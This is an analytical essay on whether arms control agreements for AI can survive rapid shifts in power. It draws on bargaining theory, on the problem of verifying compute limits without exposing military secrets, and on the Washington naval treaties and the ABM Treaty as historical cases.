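War is only one way to secure a share of future benefits. Powell applies the same condition to coups, civil wars and efforts by political parties to make their policies hard to repeal. In each case, a temporarily strong side makes an inefficient move before it loses its chance. A state that expects to decline under an arms control treaty could similarly leave and build more weapons, or sabotage or attack its rival's programme.

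Leaving an agreement costs far less than a war, although an arms race might follow. This makes the agreement more fragile, because keeping it saves the parties less. In the strait example, if leaving costs each side 0.02, rather than the 0.1 a war would cost, but still secures 80 per cent of the tolls for the declining state, then leaving is worth 1.58 to that state. If the share it could secure by leaving falls to 50 per cent next year, the most it can get by staying is 1.52, so a deal that would have survived the threat of war fails.

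But a state can seldom gain as much by leaving a treaty as by winning a war. If leaving secured only 70 per cent of the tolls, leaving would be worth 1.38, and the deal would hold unless the declining state's prospects fell below 0.36. Whether a treaty holds therefore depends a great deal on what leaving would achieve. Boral could quit its treaty and openly build 80 more missiles, which would restore its deterrent until Arden's software improved again. Sabotage might give Boral some time. An attack on Arden's data centres might give it more, but most governments would find the risk appalling.

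The calculation also favors treaties by letting the rising state hand over all of this year's tolls to compensate the declining state for next year. A missile treaty has no obvious way to do that. If the rising state could hand over only 0.8 of this year's tolls in the original example, peace would be worth 1.4 to the declining state even with next year's chance at 0.5, less than the 1.5 it would get from war. A rising state that cannot hand over enough in advance may be unable to save an agreement it badly wants.

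Whether a shift in power is too fast for an agreement depends partly on how often the parties can revise its terms. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, point out that Powell's mechanism requires power to shift before any negotiation can take place. If the two sides can keep adjusting the terms, the rising state can extract small concessions one after another, and nobody has to fight. An eighteen-month shift would be too quick for a process as slow as New START's, but a standing commission with the power to change limits every month might cope with it.

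Limits on AI itself would raise a further difficulty because they would restrict a source of future power. States have faced this before with strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up such territory is weaker in the next negotiation and has to give up more. Fearon found, in work Powell summarises, that this need not lead to war if each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. War becomes likely when one more concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts it sharply. In Powell's own version of the model, war is certain only if that shift is fairly large. An agreement on computing power might therefore be manageable if each extra data centre shifted the balance slightly, but much harder to reach if one more could start the runaway automation of AI research.

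### Why the rising state may leave too

The declining state has reason to act before the shift, and the rising state has reason to leave the treaty after it, because the terms will by then reflect a balance of power that no longer exists. In the example with a chance of 0.3, the rising state could expect 0.6 from force next year, so it would do worse by staying in an agreement that still gave it 0.4.

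The stronger state may not need to leave the treaty, because the two states might rewrite it on terms that suit the stronger one. In Powell's simplest model, with no further shifts in power to come, a state that knows its rival's strength always prefers conceding to fighting, however much it has to concede, because war would destroy part of what they are dividing. But arms limits can be hard to rewrite quickly, and the stronger state may find it simpler to give notice that it is withdrawing.

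While the rising state is still weak, however, it often has good reason to stay in the treaty, which restrains its rival while it catches up. It leaves early only if the treaty gets in the way of its growth, for instance by banning a test it needs or letting inspectors into a building where they would learn too much. The two governments may therefore spend years reassuring each other while the rising state waits to grow stronger and its rival wonders whether it has already waited too long.

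Governments can also break agreements for domestic political reasons. Powell describes a ruling faction that goes to war because winning would help it stay in office. War would leave the country as a whole worse off than a settlement, but the faction would get a larger share of what remained, and its domestic opponents can't credibly promise to compensate it for keeping the peace. A president who expected voters to reward withdrawal from a treaty could withdraw for similar reasons, regardless of how the military balance was shifting.

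### How well does the theory fit the evidence?

As Powell acknowledges, the mathematics proves that bargaining must fail under certain conditions, but not that those conditions explain any particular war. He finds the best direct evidence in legislatures, where an election can transfer power overnight. Rui de Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending, when they were politically weak. They apparently expected to lose office soon and wanted to restrain whoever came next.

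The balance of power between states usually shifts more slowly. Powell suggested in earlier work that differences in economic growth produce shifts too small to cause wars in this way, though he admitted that it is very hard to put realistic numbers into such a simple model. Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) later showed that shifts too small to cause war in any one period can still cause it if they continue long enough, because the losses add up. A government could therefore have reason to act against a rival whose AI lead grew only slightly each year, if it saw no prospect of that growth ending.

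In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley had people bargain for real money over a resource while their bargaining strength changed. When the game was more likely to continue, they reached more wasteful outcomes, as the theory predicts. The experiment alone is a weak basis for defence policy, since the participants risked only small sums and had no military advisers, but it suggests that ordinary people can follow the reasoning well enough to act on it.

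In 1953, the United States had a temporary lead because the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. In a letter to his secretary of state that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". The country might then have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. Powell treats this as a separate mechanism, in which a state attacks because one war looks cheaper than deterring its rival forever, even though it could do so. Arms control lowers the cost of deterrence, so losing a treaty could make attacking more tempting. Eisenhower did not start a war, though, and the Soviet Union went on to build its arsenal.

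Leventoğlu and Slantchev raise the most serious objection. They argue that a good theory of war should explain why wars stop as well as why they start. If a state fights because it can't trust its rival's promises, a few years of fighting seem unlikely to change that unless one side destroys the other. Yet by their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended before either side had won a total military victory. If the two sides could make peace without solving the commitment problem, that problem may not have caused the war.

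Their own model treats war as a series of battles with a chance to negotiate before each one. The threat of a long and ruinous war could deter surprise attacks, but neither state believes it because both would want to make peace soon after the first battle. Peace can last only after they have destroyed so much that they have little left to gain. A large, rapid shift in power is therefore not enough to cause a war in this model. The size of the shift also depends on what the states choose, so anyone who blames a war on shifting power has to explain why the states didn't choose something safer.

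The objection also applies to treaties. A declining state that leaves a treaty and builds more weapons may find that its rival is still growing just as fast and is now free of limits too. If it foresees this, it may stay. Some treaties could therefore survive a large shift in power because leaving would not stop it.

### Visible and hidden programmes

Powell's model of preventive war treats shifts in power as outside states' control. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro object in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts come from military programmes that governments choose to start. If a rival could detect such a programme, its threat to attack may deter a government from starting one. The threat is believable only if the shift would harm the rival more than a war would.

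A hidden programme is more dangerous. A state may hope to finish its weapon before anyone notices. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on ambiguous evidence, even when the state isn't building anything. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

AI programmes combine both cases. A rival can photograph a very large data centre from orbit, but can't tell from the image whether the computers inside are training a model to hunt submarines or answering customers' emails. Boral was in a worse position, because Arden might not have needed a new building for its tracking system.

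### Would a government attack a rival's AI programme?

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises it as a situation in which rivals would answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. If every state expected that response, none would make the bid. This is close to Debs and Monteiro's visible case, and the threat works only if rivals can tell an aggressive bid from an ordinary research programme.

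Katzke and Futerman think attacking a rival's superintelligence project could be rational, and they regard this as a reason not to race. If superintelligence would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, as supporters of racing claim, then China or Russia would have to treat an American project as a threat to its survival. An all-out attack would invite nuclear retaliation, so Katzke and Futerman expect something more limited, such as a cyber attack or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, and perhaps even small nuclear weapons. A government might gamble that the war would stay limited. It would have to attack before the project succeeded, because afterwards it would have no deterrent left.

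They allow three exceptions: a rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, the project might stay secret, or the rival might believe it could win the race itself. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. The third exception should not reassure the racers much, because a rival that expects to win must be close behind.

The first exception may matter more than they allow. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assumes that China will watch American AI closely and that American companies probably can't keep it from following their technical progress. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. A government can have excellent intelligence about a rival's AI and still not believe that the AI is dangerous.

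*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which the race for AGI might lead to preventive war, and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

That second finding fits Powell's theory quite well. A state with a monopoly on AGI becomes the declining state once a rival starts to catch up. It knows from experience what its advantage is worth, and AGI might have made an attack easier for it. A state that fears a rival's future AGI has to guess how powerful the system will be and when it will arrive. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, this uncertainty may make leaders desperate to act, or unwilling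 to take a huge risk over a danger they can't measure.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' premise only for the sake of argument. Burdette and Demelash estimate how likely war is, taking into account the chance that leaders never come to believe that premise. Someone could accept both arguments and conclude that preventive war is unlikely now but would become much more likely if leaders came to believe the premise.

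In response to this research, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asks in *Import AI 430* (2025) whether it is better to explain to policymakers how much powerful AI could change the world, or mostly to avoid the subject and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. Most people would say it is crazy to keep governments uninformed, but he thinks that answer is less secure than it sounds. Informing them is probably still right, since they will hear about powerful AI anyway, and from people with something to sell.

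Sabotage can be likely even when war is not. Nuclear weapons make war between great powers so destructive that, in Powell's terms, the surplus from peace is enormous, and only an enormous shift in power could exceed it. A cyber attack that ruins a training run puts much less of that surplus at risk, especially if the victim can't tell who did it. Karl Mueller notes that attackers could keep sabotage or an assassination secret, and a state can't deter attacks it can't trace. Covert interference therefore seems much more likely than open attack, and it could seriously damage a treaty. A state might suspect the other party of sabotage and stop cooperating, or blame it for an accident.

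Threats of sabotage would probably not make any of this safer. They might deter an open race, but they would also give each government a reason to hide its data centres and to suspect an attack whenever something failed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore argues for mutual restraint and assurance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should become resilient enough to survive a rival's breakthrough, so that it doesn't have to prevent one.

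## Can compliance be checked without exposing military secrets?

Governments often refuse to let inspectors in, even when they are keeping to the rules. A government suspected of running a secret AI programme may therefore turn a rival's inspectors away even if it has nothing to hide and admitting them could spare both sides an arms race.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain these refusals by the transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets useful for an attack. An inspector checking a base for banned missiles may also learn how many soldiers guard it and where its radar is weak. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state can dispel that fear by giving inspectors enough access, unless giving that access is too dangerous.

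### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much?

In the model, one state could arm and the other watches it. In each period, the watching state either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, which can stand for an invasion, sabotage, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept, and whether to invest secretly in arms. If the investment fails, the state has to try again. The watching state may detect a failed attempt, and is more likely to if the other state is open to monitoring. It always learns of a successful one, because a newly armed state wants to show its strength and demand more.

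A deal holds only if cheating doesn't pay. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret attempt succeeds, *k* its cost, and *G* how much better off success would leave the cheat than the collapse of the deal. Let *S* be what the deal saves the two states between them. This is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance, and so the most it can take away as a punishment. If monitoring catches a failed attempt with probability *τ*, then, apart from a small discount for delay, the condition is:

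(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose the cheat gives up 2 to make an attempt, which has a 10 per cent chance of success, success is worth 60, and the deal saves the cheat 10. Cheating then gains 4 on average, so deterring it takes at least a 40 per cent chance of losing the 10. Successful attempts reveal themselves, which accounts for 10 percentage points, and monitoring must add the other 30 by catching a third of the failed attempts. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent, cheating gains 7 on average, and monitoring must catch about 65 per cent of the failures.

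Spies and satellites can sometimes provide the required level of monitoring, which allows what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise the state that could arm has to admit inspectors or hand over information, which makes it an open deal. But too much openness can also prevent a deal, because the watching state may learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces. Suppose this happens once monitoring catches more than half of failed attempts. With a 10 per cent chance of success, any level between a third and a half would support a deal, but with a 15 per cent chance no level would, because the required level would be above half.

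In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. The model also implies that a refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of guilt. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that a state without a deal stays closed to protect its position in a war, even though everyone knows it is arming.

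### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. American intelligence could not have verified a deal on its own, since Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Inspectors would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in those palaces and relied on the same office for protection, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials nevertheless took his obstruction as a sign that he had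 weapons.

Debs and Monteiro traced the Iraq War to uncertainty about what Iraq was building. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections didn't remove this uncertainty because inspectors would also have seen other things Iraq wanted to keep secret. Their account leaves some room for doubt, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have continued even after perfect inspections.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could watch being built, but failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory making passenger aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain resisted them because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. If inspectors revealed this, France would have reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

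The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty throughout the Cold War. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, until their own government realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Both sides later settled on narrower inspections. The American proposal limited inspectors to one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987, even though the Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations.

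Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. Other obstacles were often present too, so the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that arming. But it explains why governments that wanted limits argued for so long about who could enter which buildings.

### Why a missile is easier to check than a model

Some weapons make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines 24 military technologies, some in more than one period, for 29 cases in total. It classifies each case by two characteristics. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets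 an inspector might learn.

| | Few specialised uses | Many uses in the military or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, aircraft and tanks: deals that avoid or restrict inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no deals |

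Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner of their chart a "dead zone". Only one of the five technologies there is covered by a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Satellites moved into this corner in the 1970s as they became more capable and more widely used. When American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

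Long-range nuclear missiles, by contrast, became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States and the Soviet Union then agreed on missile limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe think the change in the rockets mattered in its own right, since better photographs of two identical rockets would not have shown which one carried a warhead.

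AI differs from a missile in both respects. A model's owner can switch it from civilian to military work without moving any equipment, so an inspector might need to examine the software itself to tell the two apart. Because armed forces and companies use AI for so many things, the inspection could expose targeting methods, trade secrets and weaknesses in other systems. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and they suggest that governments regulate how states use AI rather than which systems they possess. A government could then respond only after a rival had misused AI.

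This is a forecast, not one of their 29 cases. They excluded technologies that only make other weapons work better, which would probably have ruled out AI. Most proposals for AI agreements also try to avoid the dead zone by inspecting hardware instead of software. Nuclear safeguards are a somewhat encouraging precedent. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but governments admit inspectors because the plant reveals little about their armies. A large data centre might reveal similarly little if it only trained AI, but many also hold customers' data and commercial secrets, and some do military work.

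### What inspectors of an AI agreement could check

The most concrete proposals limit the compute that anyone may use to train a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime that bans training runs above a set size, moves large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and tracks new chips from the factory. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. He considers new chips easier to track than old ones because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Smugglers may have moved some of the chips already sold without leaving records, and a government that expects a ban may stockpile more in advance. It may also refuse to let anyone count the chips in its military data centres.

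*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could find undeclared sites using satellite and infrared images and the records of companies that supply data-centre equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips is detectable. That figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies might find smaller sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hiding ten times as many chips under the sea would be very difficult, because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. Hiding them in an ordinary-looking industrial building would be much easier.

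At a declared site, inspectors could watch the gates and install cameras to check that nobody adds or removes chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that joint monitoring of the perimeter and gates could be ready within two years, partly because START, an earlier US-Russian nuclear treaty, included similar monitoring. This protects secrets fairly well because inspectors can stay outside, but it would miss a prohibited training run on chips that never left the building.

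Inspectors can learn a little more from power use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors measure a data centre's electricity, heat and network traffic from outside. Full power use at a building declared idle would be suspicious. But power readings don't show what a busy chip is computing, and they become harder to interpret when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

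Inspectors would also need to examine training runs, because most proposals let companies keep running existing models. A meter on each chip could record how much computing it had done. A developer could use a proof of training to show that a run had followed the rules without handing over the model or its data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 hardware methods and finds that most of those ready for use only monitor chips or support administrative enforcement. A treaty would most need on-chip meters, proofs of training and remote off-switches, but these are still in research and development.

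Even reliable meters would miss training on chips outside the system. A developer could split one large run across many small clusters, each below the size that requires monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic between them, though he acknowledges that a competent adversary might disguise that traffic. If nobody trusted the meters, governments could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that they were off. This would reveal very little, but the chips would do no useful work during the shutdown.

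Model evaluations, which test what a model can do, come closest to measuring what governments worry about. Inspectors could ask a model to plan a cyber attack or identify missile launchers in satellite images. But they could not be sure that the model they tested was the one the army used, or that its owner would not train it further after they left. The model might also do poorly only because the inspectors had asked the wrong questions. A government would be unlikely to welcome an accurate test of its best targeting system, because its rival would learn what the system could do and perhaps how to defeat it.

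Nuclear inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no comparable measurement that experts on both sides would accept. Researchers are trying to trace how a model reaches its answers, but their methods cannot yet prove that it is harmless.

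Some engineers would instead build the rules into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could confirm what the chip had done and block prohibited uses without showing an inspector the work. If it worked, it would come close to the monitoring that Coe and Vaynman's model needs, which proves compliance and reveals nothing else. It might also help a state make believable promises about its future conduct.

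But both sides would have to trust the design, and people have long suspected American intelligence of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor, and that the chip should lock if the processors' outputs differ. They also propose that independent inspectors take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a manufacturer altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If it altered only one, the chance would be one in a thousand, and one might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model. The system would also miss chips made secretly without the second processor or stockpiled before the rules began.

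Inspectors could therefore start counting chips and watching gates fairly soon, at least at sites they knew about. They are much less ready to check what the chips do. Another gap is how American and Chinese inspectors would verify each other's enforcement, which *How to Catch a GPU* explicitly leaves aside.

### A limit that decays

A fixed limit on compute becomes weaker each year, even if everyone obeys it, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a dangerous capability that needs the full permitted compute today will need a third of that amount in one year and a ninth in two. After two years, a developer using the full allowance could train a model that would need nine times the allowance today.

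The parties could compensate by cutting the limit by two-thirds each year, though New START's slow amendment procedure would have been a poor model for this. Inspectors would also have to search for smaller clusters as the limit fell. If a prohibited run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, then with threefold annual progress, 10,000 could complete it in the same time after about 25 months. After that, a cheat could use a facility smaller than public research has shown to be detectable.

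How quickly this would happen depends on estimates that differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is about a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a margin of error from 1.8-fold to more than sixfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines a threefold gain from the main training stage with another threefold gain from later refinements, the latter based on an informal estimate from Anthropic, for a ninefold gain in total.

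Barnett gives a range of threefold to 60-fold from several studies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds a range of twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but calls the method quite unreliable.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Months until a run needing 100,000 chips needs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest direct comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2-fold | 40 |
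| Language models in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7-fold | 28 |
| Lower end of Barnett's range | 3-fold | 25 |
| Both training stages in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 9-fold | 13 |
| Median direct comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10-fold | 12 |
| Upper end of Barnett's range | 60-fold | 7 |
| Highest direct comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 400-fold | 5 |

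The highest figures deserve little weight. The estimates disagree partly because some cover only the main training stage, while others include everything that improves the finished model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that current estimates all assume new methods help equally at every scale. If they mostly help very large runs, a small hidden cluster would gain less than the table suggests. Even so, a treaty-maker can't safely assume that a compute limit will last longer than two or three years without revision.

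A treaty could try to slow the decay by restricting research into more efficient training. Barnett thinks a pause lasting more than a few months would require some restriction of this kind. But research is even harder to inspect than chips. Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and acknowledges that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Foreign officials who read a company's training code would learn the secrets it most wants to keep. If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviewing human researchers would no longer be enough.

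### Would one side cheat while the other complied?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think all this effort would only help China. They argue that courts and regulators would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own companies didn't have to. China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it secretly caught up. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible because the same model can draft both a legal document and a phishing campaign. They would rather the United States deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them. According to a note in the article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing the verification argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

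The United States would need more access to China than China would need to the United States, and this asymmetry is a serious problem. An American company hiding a large cluster would have to worry about journalists, courts and its own employees, so China could learn a good deal without sending inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that a closed state would also find access more dangerous to grant, because inspectors could discover more that it had kept secret.

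But Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, export controls, depends on some of the same abilities as a treaty. To deny China chips, the United States has to know where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg describe smuggling through Singapore and Chinese access to American chips through cloud services. If these leaks make a treaty unenforceable, they also weaken export controls. Export controls have the advantage of not requiring China's consent, but they don't give American inspectors access to Chinese data centres.

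Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that, in their historical example, other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles. Those governments lacked the will to act, so better inspections would not have helped. Whether China would cheat matters less than whether others would discover it in time and respond. Coe and Vaynman's model does not require perfect detection, and the intermediate-range missile treaty didn't have it. A government may accept that it will miss small violations if it expects to catch any large enough to matter before they produce an advantage.

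The faster AI shifts military power, the less time inspectors have to find violations. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each month of finding a hidden data centre, and the other side needs six months to respond. If the data centre takes 18 months to produce a usable military advantage, inspectors have 12 months to find it, and their chance of success is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93 per cent. If it takes nine months, they have three, and their chance falls to 49 per cent. Efficiency gains could shorten the time even further. If efficiency tripled over the next year, a hidden cluster that needs 18 months for a training run today would then need only six, which would leave inspectors no time to find it.

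To restore the 93 per cent chance in the nine-month case, inspectors would have to raise their monthly chance of finding the data centre from 20 to 59 per cent. They would probably need to visit more places at shorter notice, including military bases, and governments are least willing to give that kind of access. A rapid power shift therefore increases the monitoring a treaty needs without making it any safer for the inspected state.

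Preparing the response in advance would expose fewer secrets than giving inspectors more access. If the other side could respond in two months instead of six, inspectors would have seven months to find the nine-month violation and a 79 per cent chance of doing so without any extra access. A government might, for example, keep a reserve of AI chips switched off under foreign inspection, ready to restart if its rival cheated. But the reserve would also let that government break out of the treaty faster, so its rival would want one too.

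## What happened to earlier treaties when weapons and power changed?

The main naval limits of the 1920s lasted only fourteen years, even though battleships should have been among the easier weapons to limit. A battleship took three or four years to build, so a navy that broke its limits gave other countries years of warning. A government could switch a reserve of AI chips back on quickly, which would give much less warning.

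### The naval limits of 1922 to 1936

In 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships. Britain and the United States could keep 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan's limit was therefore 60 percent of America's. The United States partly offset this gap by promising not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, since its fleet would have had to cross an ocean to fight in Northeast Asia. Maurer judges in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that this promise gave Japan a substantial advantage in the region.

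The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the race in battleships, but navies kept competing in ships it restricted less. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but didn't limit how many a country could build, so the big navies started building cruisers of almost exactly that size. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed much of this gap by capping the total tonnage of British, American and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan then put more money into land-based naval bombers, which neither treaty covered, and some of its new cruisers weighed more than it admitted.

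Meanwhile, Japanese politics turned against the treaties. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1932 young naval officers murdered the prime minister. Admirals who had supported the limits lost influence to others who thought the ratio humiliating. At talks in 1934, Japan demanded the same limits as Britain and the United States. Both countries refused, and in December Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. It entered service in December 1941, seven years after the notice.

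A shift in power explains part of this. Japan had built nearly up to its limits, while the United States had left many of its permitted ships unbuilt, so Japan's actual naval strength relative to the United States was better than six to ten. In March 1934 Congress voted to build up to the limits, so Japan could expect to lose that advantage.

Leaving the naval treaty was a poor way for Japan to protect its position relative to the United States. Some Japanese admirals had accepted the ratio because it held back a country with far more industry than their own. They were proved right in 1940, when Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 per cent. A government thinking only about its military prospects would probably have stayed, so domestic politics seems to have been the main reason Japan left. Technology mattered less. Aircraft were starting to make battleships obsolete, but Japan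 didn't leave for that reason, and it went on to build the biggest battleships in history.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 to 2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors per site. If neither country could protect its cities, neither could expect to survive retaliation after starting a nuclear war.

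The American officials behind the treaty wanted different things from it. President Johnson had proposed limits in the 1960s to avoid an expensive race. President Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to build defences because he believed American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than any the Soviet Union could make. In 1969 he proposed building them at a dozen sites. The Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie.

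According to Maurer, Laird then supported a strict limit because Congress would not pay for the full system any time soon, and a limit would stop the Soviet Union from building what the United States could not. When Congress began to look more generous, he regretted this and pushed for four American sites to every Soviet one. Nixon settled for equal numbers. But Laird and his allies kept the right to keep testing at a permitted site and to research more exotic defences. They also got a "supreme interests" exit clause, which the Soviet negotiators had thought unnecessary. They saw the treaty as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until American technology and voters were ready.

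By the late 1990s many of their successors thought that time had come. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia's economy was about 3 per cent the size of America's at market exchange rates. Smaller hostile states were acquiring missiles that a modest defence might stop. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that Russia was complying with it. The Soviet Union had earlier broken it by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade one, but had later corrected the violation.

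The change in power played a larger part in ending this treaty than it did in the naval case. The United States had become much stronger, wanted new terms, couldn't get them and left, much as Powell's theory predicts a rising state would. Perkovich reports that many foreign observers drew the troubling conclusion that the United States thought itself strong enough to leave agreements without severe consequences. Russia's immediate response was mild. The day after the treaty ended, it abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never entered into force.

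The United States left the treaty because of what its defences might one day be able to do, but the technology was less ready than its supporters had hoped. By 2017 the country had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 that the treaty would have allowed at a single site. The treaty would still have prohibited them, because it banned any defence of the whole country. But the interceptors hardly changed what either side could expect to win by force.

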